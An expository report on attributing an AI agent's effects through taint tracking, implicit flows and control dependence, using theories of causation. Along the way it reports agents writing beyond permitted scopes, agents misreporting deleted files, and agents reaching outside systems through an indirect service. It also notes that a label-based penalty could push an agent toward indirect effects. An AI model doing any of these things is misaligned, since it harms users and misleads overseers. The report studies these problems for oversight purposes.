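# Implicit flows, control dependence and omissions in tracking an AI agent's effects

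## What it means to track an agent's effects

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop: a user states a task in ordinary language, and the model calls a tool (a search, a command, a write to a file), receives the result, and calls the next one. Tracking the agent's effects means listing what it changes along the way: the files, services, records and human choices that are as they are because of the agent.

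Tracking an agent's effects requires a rule for which parts of the world's state count as the agent's doing. The parts that count under a given method are the attributed effects of the run. Methods that look equally sensible can give very different attributed effects for the same run.

### Why anyone would want the list

One reason to track an agent's effects is to discourage side effects. A developer who wants to penalise an agent for damage along the way must first know what it changed, and task success is a poor guide to that. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task had an explicit set of permitted writes, and a deterministic program compared the agent's writes with that set. The agent made at least one write outside the set in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal.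 In a typical violation, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Ambiguous requests raise these figures, because on those tasks any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the agent made a write outside the set in 4.1% of the successful runs.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same pattern in coding agents "harmful success" and warns that a finished task reassures the user, who then doesn't notice the deleted file or weakened permission.

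Another reason to track an agent's effects is to work out who or what was responsible after something has gone wrong. The agent's own account is not a reliable source for this. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where a report of an incident or exploit recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Just after erasing a file, one agent announced that no problems had occurred. People post reports when things break, so these percentages describe accidents and don't show how often accidents happen. An independent record would help establish responsibility, but even a perfect account of an irreversible action comes too late to stop it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026)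 therefore separates the evidence needed to reconstruct a harm from the information needed to interrupt it.

Security engineers usually limit what an agent may access by granting it only the permissions its task requires. But an agent can also access things through other programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an example, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with restricted network access used a shared service for fetching software packages, which sent outside requests on their behalf. The agents then compromised systems at two companies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this to blocking direct connections while leaving an indirect path open. A list of what the agents touched directly would also have missed what they did through the service.

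### Sources, labels and sinks

The standard tool for following influence through a program is taint tracking: attach a label to data from a chosen source, and pass the label on to whatever the program computes from it. A sink is a place where someone checks for the label. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, work through a program of three lines:

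```
x := 2 * get_input()
y := 5 + x
goto y
```

The source is `get_input()`, which returns whatever the user typed. If the user typed 20, that value enters with a label. The constant 2 has no label, but an arithmetic result is labelled if either operand is, so `x` becomes 40 and is labelled. On the next line `y` becomes 45, also labelled, although 45 appears nowhere in the input. The third line, the sink, jumps to instruction number `y`. An outsider who can choose that number can take over the program, so the tracker halts the run when it detects the label on `y`.

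A tracker overtaints when it labels a value that does not derive from the source, and it undertaints when it misses a real flow from source to sink. In attack detection, the main example Schwartz and colleagues use, overtainting means a false alarm and undertainting means a missed attack.

A single yes-or-no label works for a single source. For anything richer one needs to know which labels outrank which, and what happens when data with different labels mix. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the general scheme. Her simplest example has two labels, L for unconfidential and H for confidential. Information may flow from L to H and never from H to L, which puts H above L. The join of two labels, written ⊕, is the lowest label that stands at or above both:

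$$L \oplus L = L, \qquad L \oplus H = H, \qquad H \oplus H = H$$

Suppose an employee's salary has the label H and the number of working days in a year has the label L. A program divides the salary by the number of working days to get a daily rate, and the rate has the label L ⊕ H, which is H.

Denning uses the statement `c := a + b` to show why the result can't have a lower label than its operands. When `b` is zero, the statement just copies `a` into `c`, so a rule that gave the sum a lower label than `a` would let anyone lower a secret's label by adding zero to it.

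Labels do not have to be ranked in a single order. Denning also uses sets of properties as labels, where the join of two labels is the union of their sets, so a document that draws on medical and financial records has a label that contains both "medical" and "financial". Sets would also distinguish between two agents, since the label on a file that combines their work would contain both names.

Systems built around language models already use this method. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes systems that, before each tool call, check the labels on the call's arguments and on the context that produced the call.

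### Turning the picture round

In security work, a source is usually where confidential or untrusted information enters a program, and a sink is where it leaves, as *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) defines them. Work on agents also tracks information from source to sink. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which adapts flow tracking to language-model agents, includes web-search tools among its sources, and code execution, outgoing web requests and file writing among its sinks. It treats the agent as a channel between the two, through which confidential or untrusted information might pass.

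To track an agent's effects, we treat the agent as the source. We put a label on each message it emits and each argument of its tool calls, then follow the label as it spreads to the sinks, which are files, services and people's decisions. Denning's definitions allow this use, though she did not have it in mind. Her "objects" can be files or single variables, she allows each user to count as one, and the join does not depend on what a label stands for.

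The reversal changes what the result is for. A security tracker raises an alarm when it finds a forbidden flow. Here no flow is forbidden as such, and the result is the set of labelled sinks. Overtainting now attributes things to the agent that it had no part in, and undertainting leaves out things it did. A cautious security engineer might accept a good deal of overtainting in order to miss fewer attacks. Overtainting seems much worse for someone assigning blame, because a list that includes everything is no more useful to them than an empty one.

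An agent's output may reveal very little about what it changed. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, on a project with a malicious component. The component's build script reads the user's private login key and alters the command-line configuration. The command shows none of this, so someone has to monitor the files. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that does this kind of monitoring. Every tool call adds a line to a permanent log, listing the files in the working folder that the call read and wrote, with a fingerprint of their contents.

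An agent's effects are easy to track through files. A service can also carry labels if its builders support them. But when a manager reads the agent's summary and cancels a contract, no label passes from the summary to the cancellation, so the tracker cannot follow the effect beyond the summary.

### Into the decision and out of it

Suppose an agent reads a test report and approves a software release. We can ask what influenced the approval, such as the report, the user's instructions, or a hostile comment in the code, and we can ask what the approval influenced. These questions are easy to confuse because terms like "attribution" and "provenance" are used for both.

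Program analysts have long distinguished tracing causes from tracing effects. Johnson's talk on analysing crashes, *Taint Nobody Got Time for Crash Analysis* (2013), distinguishes a backward slice, the instructions that influenced a chosen value, from a forward slice, the instructions that the value influenced. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, offers a "provenance" query for what lies upstream of an output and a separate "blast-radius" query for the later runs that a faulty input or model version affected.

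This report is about the effects of an agent's decisions. Most measurements on language-model agents look instead at what influenced a decision, largely because of prompt injection, an attack in which text on a web page or in a document hijacks an agent that reads it. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's instruction or outside content drove each tool call. *CausalArmor* (2026) tries to trace privileged actions, such as sending and executing, to particular untrusted passages.

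*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that paste values into slots in a prompt, and measures how many of those slots reach the model's output. A slot reaches the output if the output copies or transforms its content, or if the content settles a decision. In call sites from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the slots did not reach the output. The paper's tool uses the model's attention, the weights that govern how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. When set to miss about 1% of true flows, it discarded 43.9–65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model.

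Sightline improves on assuming that everything influences everything, but it measures influence only up to the agent's output. If the output is the word "approve", Sightline can help establish which slot produced the word, but not what happened as a result. When one agent's output becomes another's input, however, a tool like Sightline could help trace the first agent's effects by showing whether that input influenced the second agent's decision.

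Existing work on a decision's influence on what follows mostly forecasts that influence. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores each repair that an agent proposes for a failing web service before the agent carries it out. The score is a sum over all services within three steps of the target in a dependency map, where each service contributes its weight multiplied by a term for the action's impact on it. Three steps sufficed because, in a pilot study, cascades beyond that contributed less than 2% of the observed degradation. This method works when a dependency map already exists and the effects follow the dependencies it records.

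### A copy, an approval and a missed renewal

Imagine an agent that helps run a small company's website.

An agent writes a note about a customer's complaint, and a nightly job copies the note into the customer's record. Taint tracking handles this well. It labels the agent's text, the job copies the label along with the text, and the record is added to the list of the agent's effects. This is an explicit flow, meaning influence that passes because a program copies a value or computes from it. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) follows only explicit flows and describes that as the standard scope for analyses of its type.

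When an agent reviews a request and answers "approve", its approval may start a release of code that the company's engineers wrote earlier. Comparing the released files with everything the agent has ever written would find no match, but the release would not have gone out without the approval. Deleting the agent's text would not undo the release. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe "undo" in terms of consequences, because reverting a local file does not retract a release. To count the release among the agent's effects, a tracker must label a program's actions by the conditions under which they occur. *SPA* (2026) does this for agents by joining the label of the current control context to the labels of the data.

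The site's security certificate is due to expire on Wednesday. Browsers use this file to confirm they have reached the right site, and they warn visitors away once it has expired. The agent has a tool for renewing the certificate but doesn't use it. Overnight, the site becomes unreachable for most visitors.

When a certificate goes unrenewed and an outage follows, there is no action to label. A log like K-Dense BYOK's has a line for every action, so it has no line for the missing renewal. The measure in *Task Success Is Not Enough* takes the writes an agent made and removes the permitted ones, so an agent that makes no writes scores zero whatever happens around it. (Its separate check on the goal would catch the outage only if the goal included a valid certificate.) An omission here means an action the agent could have taken but did not. Listing the outage as one of the agent's effects therefore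 requires a claim about what the agent could have done and a baseline in which the certificate is renewed, to compare with what happened, and the log contains neither.

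## Explicit flow: why following copied data counts too little

The agent's note reaches the customer's record by explicit flow. Denning says an explicit flow to `b` occurs when a statement runs and transfers to `b` information derived from the statement's operands. Assignments and writes to files are the usual examples. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) uses a slightly different definition, in which a flow from `x` to `y` is explicit if the operations that generate it do not depend on the value of `x`.

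The statement `y := x` passes this test, since the copy happens whatever `x` contains. In `if x = 0 then y := z`, the value of `x` determines whether the copy happens, so `x` influences `y` implicitly. The statement also contains an explicit flow from `z` to `y`, which occurs only when `x` is zero.

### One rule at every assignment

A tracker that follows only explicit flows needs a single rule. Whenever a statement of the form `y := f(x1, ..., xm)` runs, `y` loses its old label and gets the join of its operands' labels:

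$$\text{label}(y) := \text{label}(x_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \text{label}(x_m)$$

Denning and Denning give constants the lowest label because storing an ordinary constant such as 99 in a variable puts no information there about any other object.

Suppose the customer's record starts with the label "sales", because the sales team wrote it, and the agent's output has the label "agent". The nightly job then runs five statements:

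| Statement | Labels on the right-hand side | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| `note := agent_output()` | agent | agent |
| `entry := date + note` | none; agent | agent |
| `record := record + entry` | sales; agent | sales, agent |
| `size := length(record)` | sales, agent | sales, agent |
| `entry := "done"` | none | none |

The last line replaces the agent's text in `entry` with a constant, and the label disappears along with the text. The tracker uses only the labels on the current operands, so it doesn't have to store the path from the agent to the record. The agent's label reaches `record` through `entry`.

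### Two programs with the same result

King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, compare two fragments of code in which `h` and `l` are each either true or false:

```
l := h

if h then l := true else l := false
```

Suppose `h` is true and has the agent's label. The plain assignment copies both the value and the label to `l`. The conditional tests `h`, takes the `then` branch and stores the constant `true`, which has no label, so `l` ends up true without the agent's label. If `h` is false, the same thing happens with `false`. The two fragments always leave the same value in `l`, but an explicit-only tracker records the agent's influence only for the plain assignment.

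A causal model would represent both fragments the same way. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) describe models in which each variable has an equation that gives its value for every setting of the others, and recommend reading the equals sign like an assignment in a program. Both fragments have the equation *l = h*, so intervening to change `h` changes `l` in both.

True-or-false values can together reveal a secret, even if each one reveals little. King and colleagues give the example of a function that compares a secret number with a number the user supplies and prints "greater" or "smaller". The function never prints the secret, but a user who halves the remaining range with each question can work out a 32-bit number in 32 questions.

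An agent's decisions can add up in the same way. A clean-up script might show an agent 500 customer records, one at a time, and delete each record if the agent answers "no". The agent's answers select one of 2⁵⁰⁰ possible tables. People wrote every word in the remaining records, so an explicit-only tracker doesn't put the agent's label on any of them.

### Causes that leave a mark

Explicit tracking closely resembles the philosophical view that a cause must pass something on to its effect. In the 1980s Wesley Salmon developed a version of this view based on marks, which are local changes to a process. On his account, a process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning that a change made at one point remains at later points without anyone making it again.

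His standard illustration is a rotating searchlight inside a large round building. A red filter in front of the lamp turns the beam red all the way to the wall. Red film held against one part of the wall turns the moving spot red only while the spot is there. So the beam is a causal process, but the moving spot isn't. The spot at one place on the wall does not cause the spot at the next.

A taint label behaves much like one of Salmon's marks. Someone attaches it once, at the source, and it is still there many steps later. But a mark on a beam of light persists by itself, whereas a label persists because the tracker applies its rule at every step. So if `x` is labelled, `y := x - x` gives `y` the label too, even though `y` is zero whatever `x` was.

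Salmon later abandoned his mark test, partly because it relied on claims about what would have happened if nobody had made the mark. He and Phil Dowe turned to conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. In Dowe's version, a causal process is the history of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction is a meeting of such processes in which they exchange some of that quantity. When a moving billiard ball hits a resting one, the resting ball gains the momentum that the moving ball loses.

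Labels are not conserved in this way, because programs copy them. If a job copies the agent's note into 10,000 records, every record gets the whole label and the original note keeps its own. So we can't use labels to measure how much of a record is the agent's doing. If a tracker keeps one label per document, a contract in which the agent changed one word has the same label as a contract the agent wrote in full.

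### Triggers and escorts

All these theories have difficulty with causes that don't seem to pass anything on. Schaffer's *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) argues that a whole type of causation involves no physical connection between cause and effect. One of its examples is the firing of a gun, which Skow's *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (2023) analyzes step by step. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge, and the powder explodes.

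The energy that drives the bullet comes from the powder, and the energy that sets off the powder comes from the spring. None of it comes from the finger. Pulling the trigger only removes an obstacle, yet it obviously causes the shot. The muscles that move the finger work the same way. In another of Schaffer's cases that Skow discusses, calcium lets a muscle fibre contract by stopping a protein from preventing the contraction.

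Dowe defends the physical view by denying that preventions and absences are genuine causes, and calls such cases "quasi-causation". Fazekas and Kampis, in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to reject physical connection because of these cases, and offer two frameworks for resisting that conclusion.

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall thinks that each side is right about a different relation. An event *e* depends on an event *c* if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. An event *c* produces *e* if *c* helps to generate or bring about *e*. The two relations usually occur together, but not in Hall's test case.

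Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy as her escort in a fighter. An enemy pilot appears, and Billy shoots him down. If Billy had not fired, the enemy would have shot Suzy down and the bombing would not have happened. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing. The fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy and has no effect on her. So the bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not help produce it. Hall reports that when he informally asked people whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, their answers varied a lot.

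He has a further reason for keeping the two relations apart. Production passes along a chain, so if *c* helps to produce *d* and *d* helps to produce *e*, then *c* helps to produce *e*. Chains of dependence can give absurd results. Without the alarm clock that woke him that morning, the enemy pilot would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot, and without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing. If we treat dependence as causation and pass it along the chain, the alarm clock helped cause the bombing, although it only put a threat in the air for Billy to remove.

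Explicit tracking resembles production here, since labels also pass along chains. Denning and Denning's flow relation is transitive by design, so if `x` flows to `y` and `y` flows to `z`, then `x` flows to `z`. This makes the method hard to repair by adding links. For example, a tracker that also passed labels from a prevention to whatever it protected would put the alarm clock's label on the bombing.

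### A job on hold

Software contains many triggers and sears. Suppose the company's marketing team has written a letter announcing a price rise and queued a job that will email it to 4,000 customers. The manager has doubts and puts a hold on the job. Every minute, a scheduler runs this line:

```
if not hold then send(letter, customers)
```

On Thursday, while tidying the queue, the agent decides the hold is out of date and sets `hold` to false. The letter goes out within a minute.

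An explicit-only tracker correctly gives `hold` the agent's label, because the agent supplied the value `false`. But the scheduler only tests `hold` and does not copy it, so the emails get the join of the labels on `letter` and `customers`, which are "marketing" and "sales". The tracker therefore lists the changed flag as the agent's only effect and treats the 4,000 emails as unrelated to the agent. If the hold had been a file and the agent had deleted it, there would be no flag to label.

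A log of the agent's actions would include the removal of the hold, and a person reading it might guess that the removal led to the emails. They would need to know what the scheduler does to guess this, since no label connects the two.

Skow's paper gives a reason to think that the agent caused the emails to go out rather than merely allowing it. He divides double prevention into two kinds. In interrupting double prevention, one thing stops another that is already holding a process back, as the trigger does with the sear. In blocking double prevention, the obstacle is stopped before it holds anything back, as when Billy shoots down the enemy pilot. Skow argues that only interrupting is causation. He doesn't discuss software, but the hold had been stopping the job since the manager set it, so removing it appears to be a clear case of interrupting.

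In a software case of blocking, a clean-up job is set to delete the company's old invoices at midnight, and the agent cancels it at noon. The next morning the invoices are still there. On Skow's view, the cancellation did not cause them to survive, because the clean-up had not begun to threaten them. On Hall's view, their survival depends on the cancellation, though the cancellation did not produce it. An explicit-only tracker puts no agent label on the invoices, as with the emails.

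### The argument that explicit tracking undercounts

The case against explicit-only tracking has three premises:

1. An explicit-only tracker attributes part of the world's state to the agent only if a chain of copies and computations leads there from the agent's output.
2. Some parts of the world's state depend on the agent's output although no such chain leads to them.
3. At least some of those parts belong on a list of the agent's effects.

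It follows that the tracker's list leaves out some of the agent's effects.

Premise 1 describes the method. Premise 2 looks secure after the conditional and the released letter, but a decent objection is that a processor does compute something from `hold`, namely which instruction to run next. On this view, the chain from the agent to the emails exists inside the machine, and the tracker misses it. The objection is correct about processors, and it suggests a remedy, labeling the program's current position. But a tracker that does this also follows implicit flows, so the objection doesn't defend explicit-only tracking.

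The main dispute is over premise 3. A strict follower of Dowe could call the emails a quasi-effect of the agent and leave them off the list. This disagreement seems to me more about vocabulary than substance, because the manager still needs to know why 4,000 customers received the letter, and the answer is that the agent removed the hold.

Hall also makes an argument about decisions in general that bears on this premise. Suppose you care only about your team winning, but you play badly, and the team is certain to win if you sit out. If you play and the team happens to win, you will have helped produce the victory, whereas if you sit out, you will have produced nothing. You should obviously still sit out, because what matters to a rational choice is how the outcome depends on what you do. The same applies to a company deciding whether to let an agent manage its job queue, unless the company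 cares about who produced what.

Premise 3 doesn't require omissions to be causes, because the agent acted when it removed the hold. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes, as Halpern and Hitchcock note. The argument also doesn't show how large the undercount is. It may be small for an agent that mostly writes text for people to file, but an agent that mostly approves, rejects and releases other people's work could have an almost empty list.

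### What explicit tracking is good for

Explicit tracking rarely labels a record that the agent didn't affect. If a record has the agent's label, some program copied the agent's output into it or computed part of it from that output. King and colleagues checked the explicit-flow alarms in their study by hand and found no false ones, though there were only 17. An expression like `x - x` gets the label even though its result doesn't depend on `x`, but such expressions are uncommon in working code.

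A more serious mistake arises when something else would have had the same effect. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw produces the shattering, but the bottle would have shattered without it. Similarly, an agent might correct a price on the website a second before a scheduled update writes the same price. The tracker correctly traces the price to the agent, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the agent made a difference to what customers paid.

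The method also takes little computation, because it needs one join per assignment and no analysis of the branches that a program might have taken. King and colleagues name inefficiency and false alarms as the two ways tracking implicit flows could waste developers' time, although they measured only the false alarms. Tools that follow explicit flows alone have a good practical record. King and colleagues mention the taint modes of Perl and Ruby, and analysers that have found places where a hostile user could insert commands into a database query.

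Sometimes people want to find only the copied content. One tool that King and colleagues describe, Scrash, traces sensitive data so that developers can remove it from crash reports before sending them. Or suppose the agent gave the wrong telephone number in a note, and the nightly job copied the note into 300 records. The company needs a list of the records that contain the number, and including approvals and released jobs would make that list harder to use.

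Hall's distinction helps to explain why the method suits this task. He argues that production is the relation that matters for persistence, so an electron now is the same electron as a moment ago only if its earlier stage helped to produce the later one. Whether the agent's wrong number is still in a record is a similar question, and we can answer it by following the chain of copies.

The method works much less well for penalties. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a penalty for every email that has the agent's label. The agent would be penalized for each email it wrote and sent itself, but not for the 4,000 it sent by removing a hold. If training worked as intended, the agent would have a reason to prefer sending emails by removing holds.

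## Control dependence: effects that follow from which branch ran

The scheduler runs the line `if not hold then send(letter, customers)`. A tracker can put the agent's label on the 4,000 emails about the price rise only if it passes on the label of the condition, `not hold`, as well as the labels of the data.

Denning and Denning call the missing kind of influence an implicit flow. There is an implicit flow from `x` to `y` when a statement specifies a flow from an arbitrary `z` to `y`, and the value of `x` determines whether that statement runs. In the scheduler's line, `x` is the hold, `z` is the letter and `y` is the customers' inboxes.

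### The compile-time rule

Denning and Denning wrote their rule for compilers, which check a program's text before anyone runs it. Each variable has a fixed label, and the compiler rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow. For a conditional, the label of the condition must be allowed to flow to every variable that either branch assigns. Volpano, Smith and Irvine, in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, give this example:

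```
if x > y then z := w else i := i + 1
```

The condition uses `x` and `y`, and the branches assign `z` and `i`. Write A ≤ B when information with label A may flow to a variable with label B, and write ⊗ for the meet of two labels, the highest label that stands at or below both. The compiler then checks that

$$\text{label}(x) \oplus \text{label}(y) \le \text{label}(z) \otimes \text{label}(i)$$

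This single comparison replaces four, one for each pairing of a variable in the condition with a variable in the branches. Loops get the same check. If a condition controls whether another procedure is called, the condition's label must be allowed to flow to everything that procedure could write. So the line `if agent_ok then nightly_job()` connects the agent to every record the nightly job could write.

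Denning and Denning used their inequalities to reject programs, but the same inequalities can also be used to decide where to put the label when tracking an agent. Someone tracking an agent fixes the label "agent" on its output, leaves the other labels open, and finds the lowest labels that satisfy every inequality. Volpano and colleagues note that standard techniques can collect such inequalities automatically. If the agent supplies `x` in the example, both `z` and `i` get the label "agent", although any one run assigns only one of them.

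In return, the rule guarantees a form of noninterference for programs that pass. Volpano and colleagues proved this for a small language with assignments, conditionals, loops and local variables. Noninterference generally means that changing one party's inputs, with all others fixed, never changes what another party observes. In their version, changing the starting values of higher variables never changes the final value of a lower one, provided the program finishes. Applied to an agent, this would mean that a variable without the agent's label ends with the same value whatever the agent said. The labelled variables would therefore include every one the agent changed, though they may also include some it didn't.

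The guarantee covers only what the program stores. Denning and Denning exclude running time, for instance, so if an agent takes 40 minutes to answer and delays every job behind it, the rule doesn't cover that delay.

### Where a condition's influence ends

In the scheduler's line, it is obvious which statement the condition governs, but programs with jumps and early exits need a general definition. The definition treats the program as a graph, with an arrow from each statement to every statement that could come next. A statement post-dominates a condition if every path from the condition to the program's end passes through the statement.

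Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren used post-dominance in 1987 to define control dependence, the relation of a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs. A statement *s* is control dependent on a condition *c* if:

1. after one outcome of *c*, every path to the end passes through *s*; and
2. after another outcome of *c*, the program can reach the end without running *s*.

Consider a script that handles the company's software releases:

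```
1  if agent_ok then
2      status := "approved"
3      if tests_pass then
4          live := build
5      checked := today
6  summary := "review finished"
```

Lines 2, 3 and 5 are control dependent on line 1, and line 4 is control dependent on line 3. Line 6 always runs, so it depends on neither condition. By this definition, line 4 is not directly dependent on line 1, because the agent's approval does not guarantee the release. But the script reaches the test in line 3 only if the agent approves, so the release depends on the agent through that test.

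A tracker must also stop applying a condition's label at the right point. Denning and Denning chose the nearest statement that every path from the condition must pass through, now called the immediate post-dominator. For the condition on line 3 this is line 5, and for the one on line 1 it is line 6. Everything that runs between a condition and its immediate post-dominator is in the condition's scope.

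### The run-time rule

A run-time tracker keeps a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of all the conditions that govern the current statement. It adds this label to everything the statement writes. If *pc* stands for the program-counter label, the rule for an assignment `y := f(x1, ..., xm)` becomes:

$$\text{label}(y) := \text{label}(x_1) \oplus \dots \oplus \text{label}(x_m) \oplus pc$$

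When the tracker reaches a condition *c*, it saves the current value of *pc* and replaces it with *pc* ⊕ label(*c*). It restores the saved value at the condition's immediate post-dominator. Many trackers do this with a stack, according to *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021), so they remove an inner condition's label before an outer one's.

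Suppose that `agent_ok` has the label "agent", `tests_pass` has the label "tests" and `build` has the label "engineers". The agent approves, the tests pass, and the release script runs as follows:

| Assignment | Program-counter label | Label from the right-hand side | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `status := "approved"` | agent | none | agent |
| `live := build` | agent, tests | engineers | agent, tests, engineers |
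| `checked := today` | agent | none | agent |
| `summary := "review finished"` | none | none | none |

A tracker that follows only explicit flows would give `live` only the engineers' label. Adding the program-counter label puts the release on the list of the agent's effects, even though the agent wrote none of the code. The same rule puts the agent's label on the 4,000 emails.

If the agent had refused, lines 2 to 5 would not have run, and the run-time rule would have labelled nothing. The compile-time rule labels `status`, `live` and `checked` whether or not the agent refuses.

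### Form and value

King and colleagues give a very short program that both rules get wrong:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 1
```

The final value of `l` is 1 whatever `h` was, yet `l` gets the label of `h`. Volpano and colleagues call Denning's conditions "purely syntactic", meaning that they depend on which variables appear where, not on the variables' values.

Ordinary offices use such programs. Suppose an agent sorts complaints into "billing" and "technical", and a script assigns each kind to whoever is on duty for it. This week Dana is on duty for both, so every complaint goes to Dana however the agent sorts it. Every assignment still has the agent's label.

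A compiler can't recognise every case of this kind, though it could easily notice two identical constants. Denning and Denning show this with a statement that sets `y` to 0 if some arbitrary computation halts. To know whether information can flow to `y`, the compiler would have to know whether the computation halts, and no program can decide that in general. Denning and Denning therefore ask whether the program's text specifies a flow, instead of whether any run would produce one. They accept that this counts some flows that never happen, such as the flow from `z` to `y` in `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`. A run-time tracker avoids that mistake because the assignment never runs. It still labels `l` in King and colleagues' program, because it observes only the executed branch.

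Lists and tables raise a related problem. If a program writes a 1 at position `i` of a list of zeros, anyone who reads the list can recover `i` by finding the 1. Denning and Denning therefore require the label of the position to flow to the list, and they give all the entries in a list the same label. Now suppose the agent picks one customer out of 4,000 for a refund. Under their rule, the whole table gets the agent's label. This makes sense for keeping the choice secret, since every unchanged entry shows that the agent did not pick that customer. But the label doesn't identify the one customer who got a refund because of the agent.

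### Errors that might happen

An exception, an error that makes a program abandon its normal sequence, can greatly extend a condition's scope. One of Hough and Bell's examples is a function that replaces the plus signs in a text with spaces and throws an exception if it finds a space already there. Because one outcome of the test on a character leaves the function, the paths from that test do not meet again until the function's exit. After the first plus sign, the tracker keeps that sign's label in the program-counter label for the rest of the function and puts it on every character that follows.

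Ignoring exceptions is not safe either. Denning and Denning describe a program that repeatedly adds a secret number to a total and writes the count of additions to a public file each time. Eventually the total gets too large to store, and the resulting error stops the program. Dividing the largest storable number by the last count gives a good estimate of the secret. Their certification rule did not detect this flow. They proposed disabling the traps for such errors unless the programmer had declared how to handle them.

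King and colleagues measured how much trouble exceptions cause in practice. They ran JLift, a compile-time checker for Java programs, on six security functions: three ways of logging in to a server and three cryptographic routines. They marked passwords, keys and the data to be encrypted as secret, and the outputs as public. JLift raised an alarm wherever secret information might reach a public output. The researchers counted an alarm as false unless they could confirm that the program could actually take the path that triggered it.

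| Function | Alarms | From explicit flows | From implicit flows | False alarms (all implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password login | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Keyboard-interactive login | 23 | 0 | 23 | 19 |
| Public-key login | 170 | 0 | 170 | 111 |
| RSA encryption | 218 | 3 | 215 | 186 |
| MD5 hashing | 209 | 4 | 205 | 199 |
| DES encryption | 260 | 10 | 250 | 207 |
| Total | 887 | 17 | 870 | 725 |

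Of the 162 true leaks, 145 were implicit, so a checker for explicit flows alone would have missed 89% of them. It would have found none of the 67 true leaks in the login functions. A login function is a reasonable model for an agent that approves requests, since most of the output that outsiders see is yes or no.

However, 83% of the implicit alarms were false. Most of the false alarms came from unchecked exceptions, which are errors that Java does not require programmers to handle, such as using an object that does not exist or reading past the end of a list. These exceptions produced 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Almost any line of Java could in principle raise one, and JLift often could not prove that a given line never would. Alarms from ordinary conditionals were false much less often, in 14 of 46 cases.

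(The paper's totals do not quite agree. Its introduction attributes 845 alarms to exceptions of all kinds, and its results section attributes 824. The lower figure fits the rest, because adding the 46 alarms from ordinary conditionals gives 870. The false alarms in its breakdown by cause add up to 720, not 725.)

In this study, King and colleagues count an alarm as true if a leak could happen, whether or not it would matter. Some of the login leaks revealed that a username was valid, but only after the user had entered the right password. A list of an agent's effects would probably include many entries like that, which are correct but of no interest to anyone.

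Scripts that run agents can fail at many points. Suppose a nightly script asks the agent to choose a discount, applies it, and then sends the day's invoices. If an impossible discount would crash the script before it sends them, the invoices depend on the agent's choice. They don't if the script handles every discount safely, but a tracker that can't prove this still has to label them as dependent.

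Programmers can remove sources of false alarms by declaring that certain errors cannot happen, but a wrong declaration also removes a true alarm. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a voting system of over 13,000 lines written in Jif, the labelled variant of Java on which JLift is based. They found 568 places where the programmers had written an empty handler for an unexpected error, and the programmers had named the error `imposs` in 429 of them.

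### Labels that pile up in loops

Web addresses write some characters as a percent sign and two digits, so `%40` stands for `@`. Hough and Bell trace labels through a function that decodes such text, using an index `i` to keep its place. At a percent sign, the function decodes the next two characters and moves `i` forward by two extra places. This move happens inside the branch that tested for the percent sign, so `i` gets the percent sign's label. The function then uses `i` to fetch every later character, so those characters get the label too. Each later percent sign adds its own label to `i` in the same way.

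The same thing could happen with a script that processes a queue of support tickets and lets the agent skip duplicates. The first skip would put the agent's label on the script's position in the queue. Every later ticket would then carry the label, including tickets the agent made no judgement about. Loops like this are a common source of label creep, in which more and more data is labelled during a run until the labels no longer help tell data apart.

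Hough and Bell report two cases from working tools. Attariyan and Flinn built a tool to find which configuration setting had caused a failure. With strict tracking of implicit flows, it identified almost every setting as a cause. Clause and Orso built a tool to find which parts of a program's input were relevant to a crash. For one program, it marked nearly all of about 15 million inputs as relevant.

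Some of these labels reflect real counterfactual dependence, the relation that the bombing has to Billy's shot. If the percent sign had been a letter, the later characters would have landed in different positions in the output. If the agent had not skipped a ticket, the customers behind it would have waited a little longer. Hough and Bell say they want to drop some dependences "despite being genuine", because people who use trackers expect a label to indicate a strong relationship. They also concede that nobody has a general definition of overtainting, since different uses call for different relationships.

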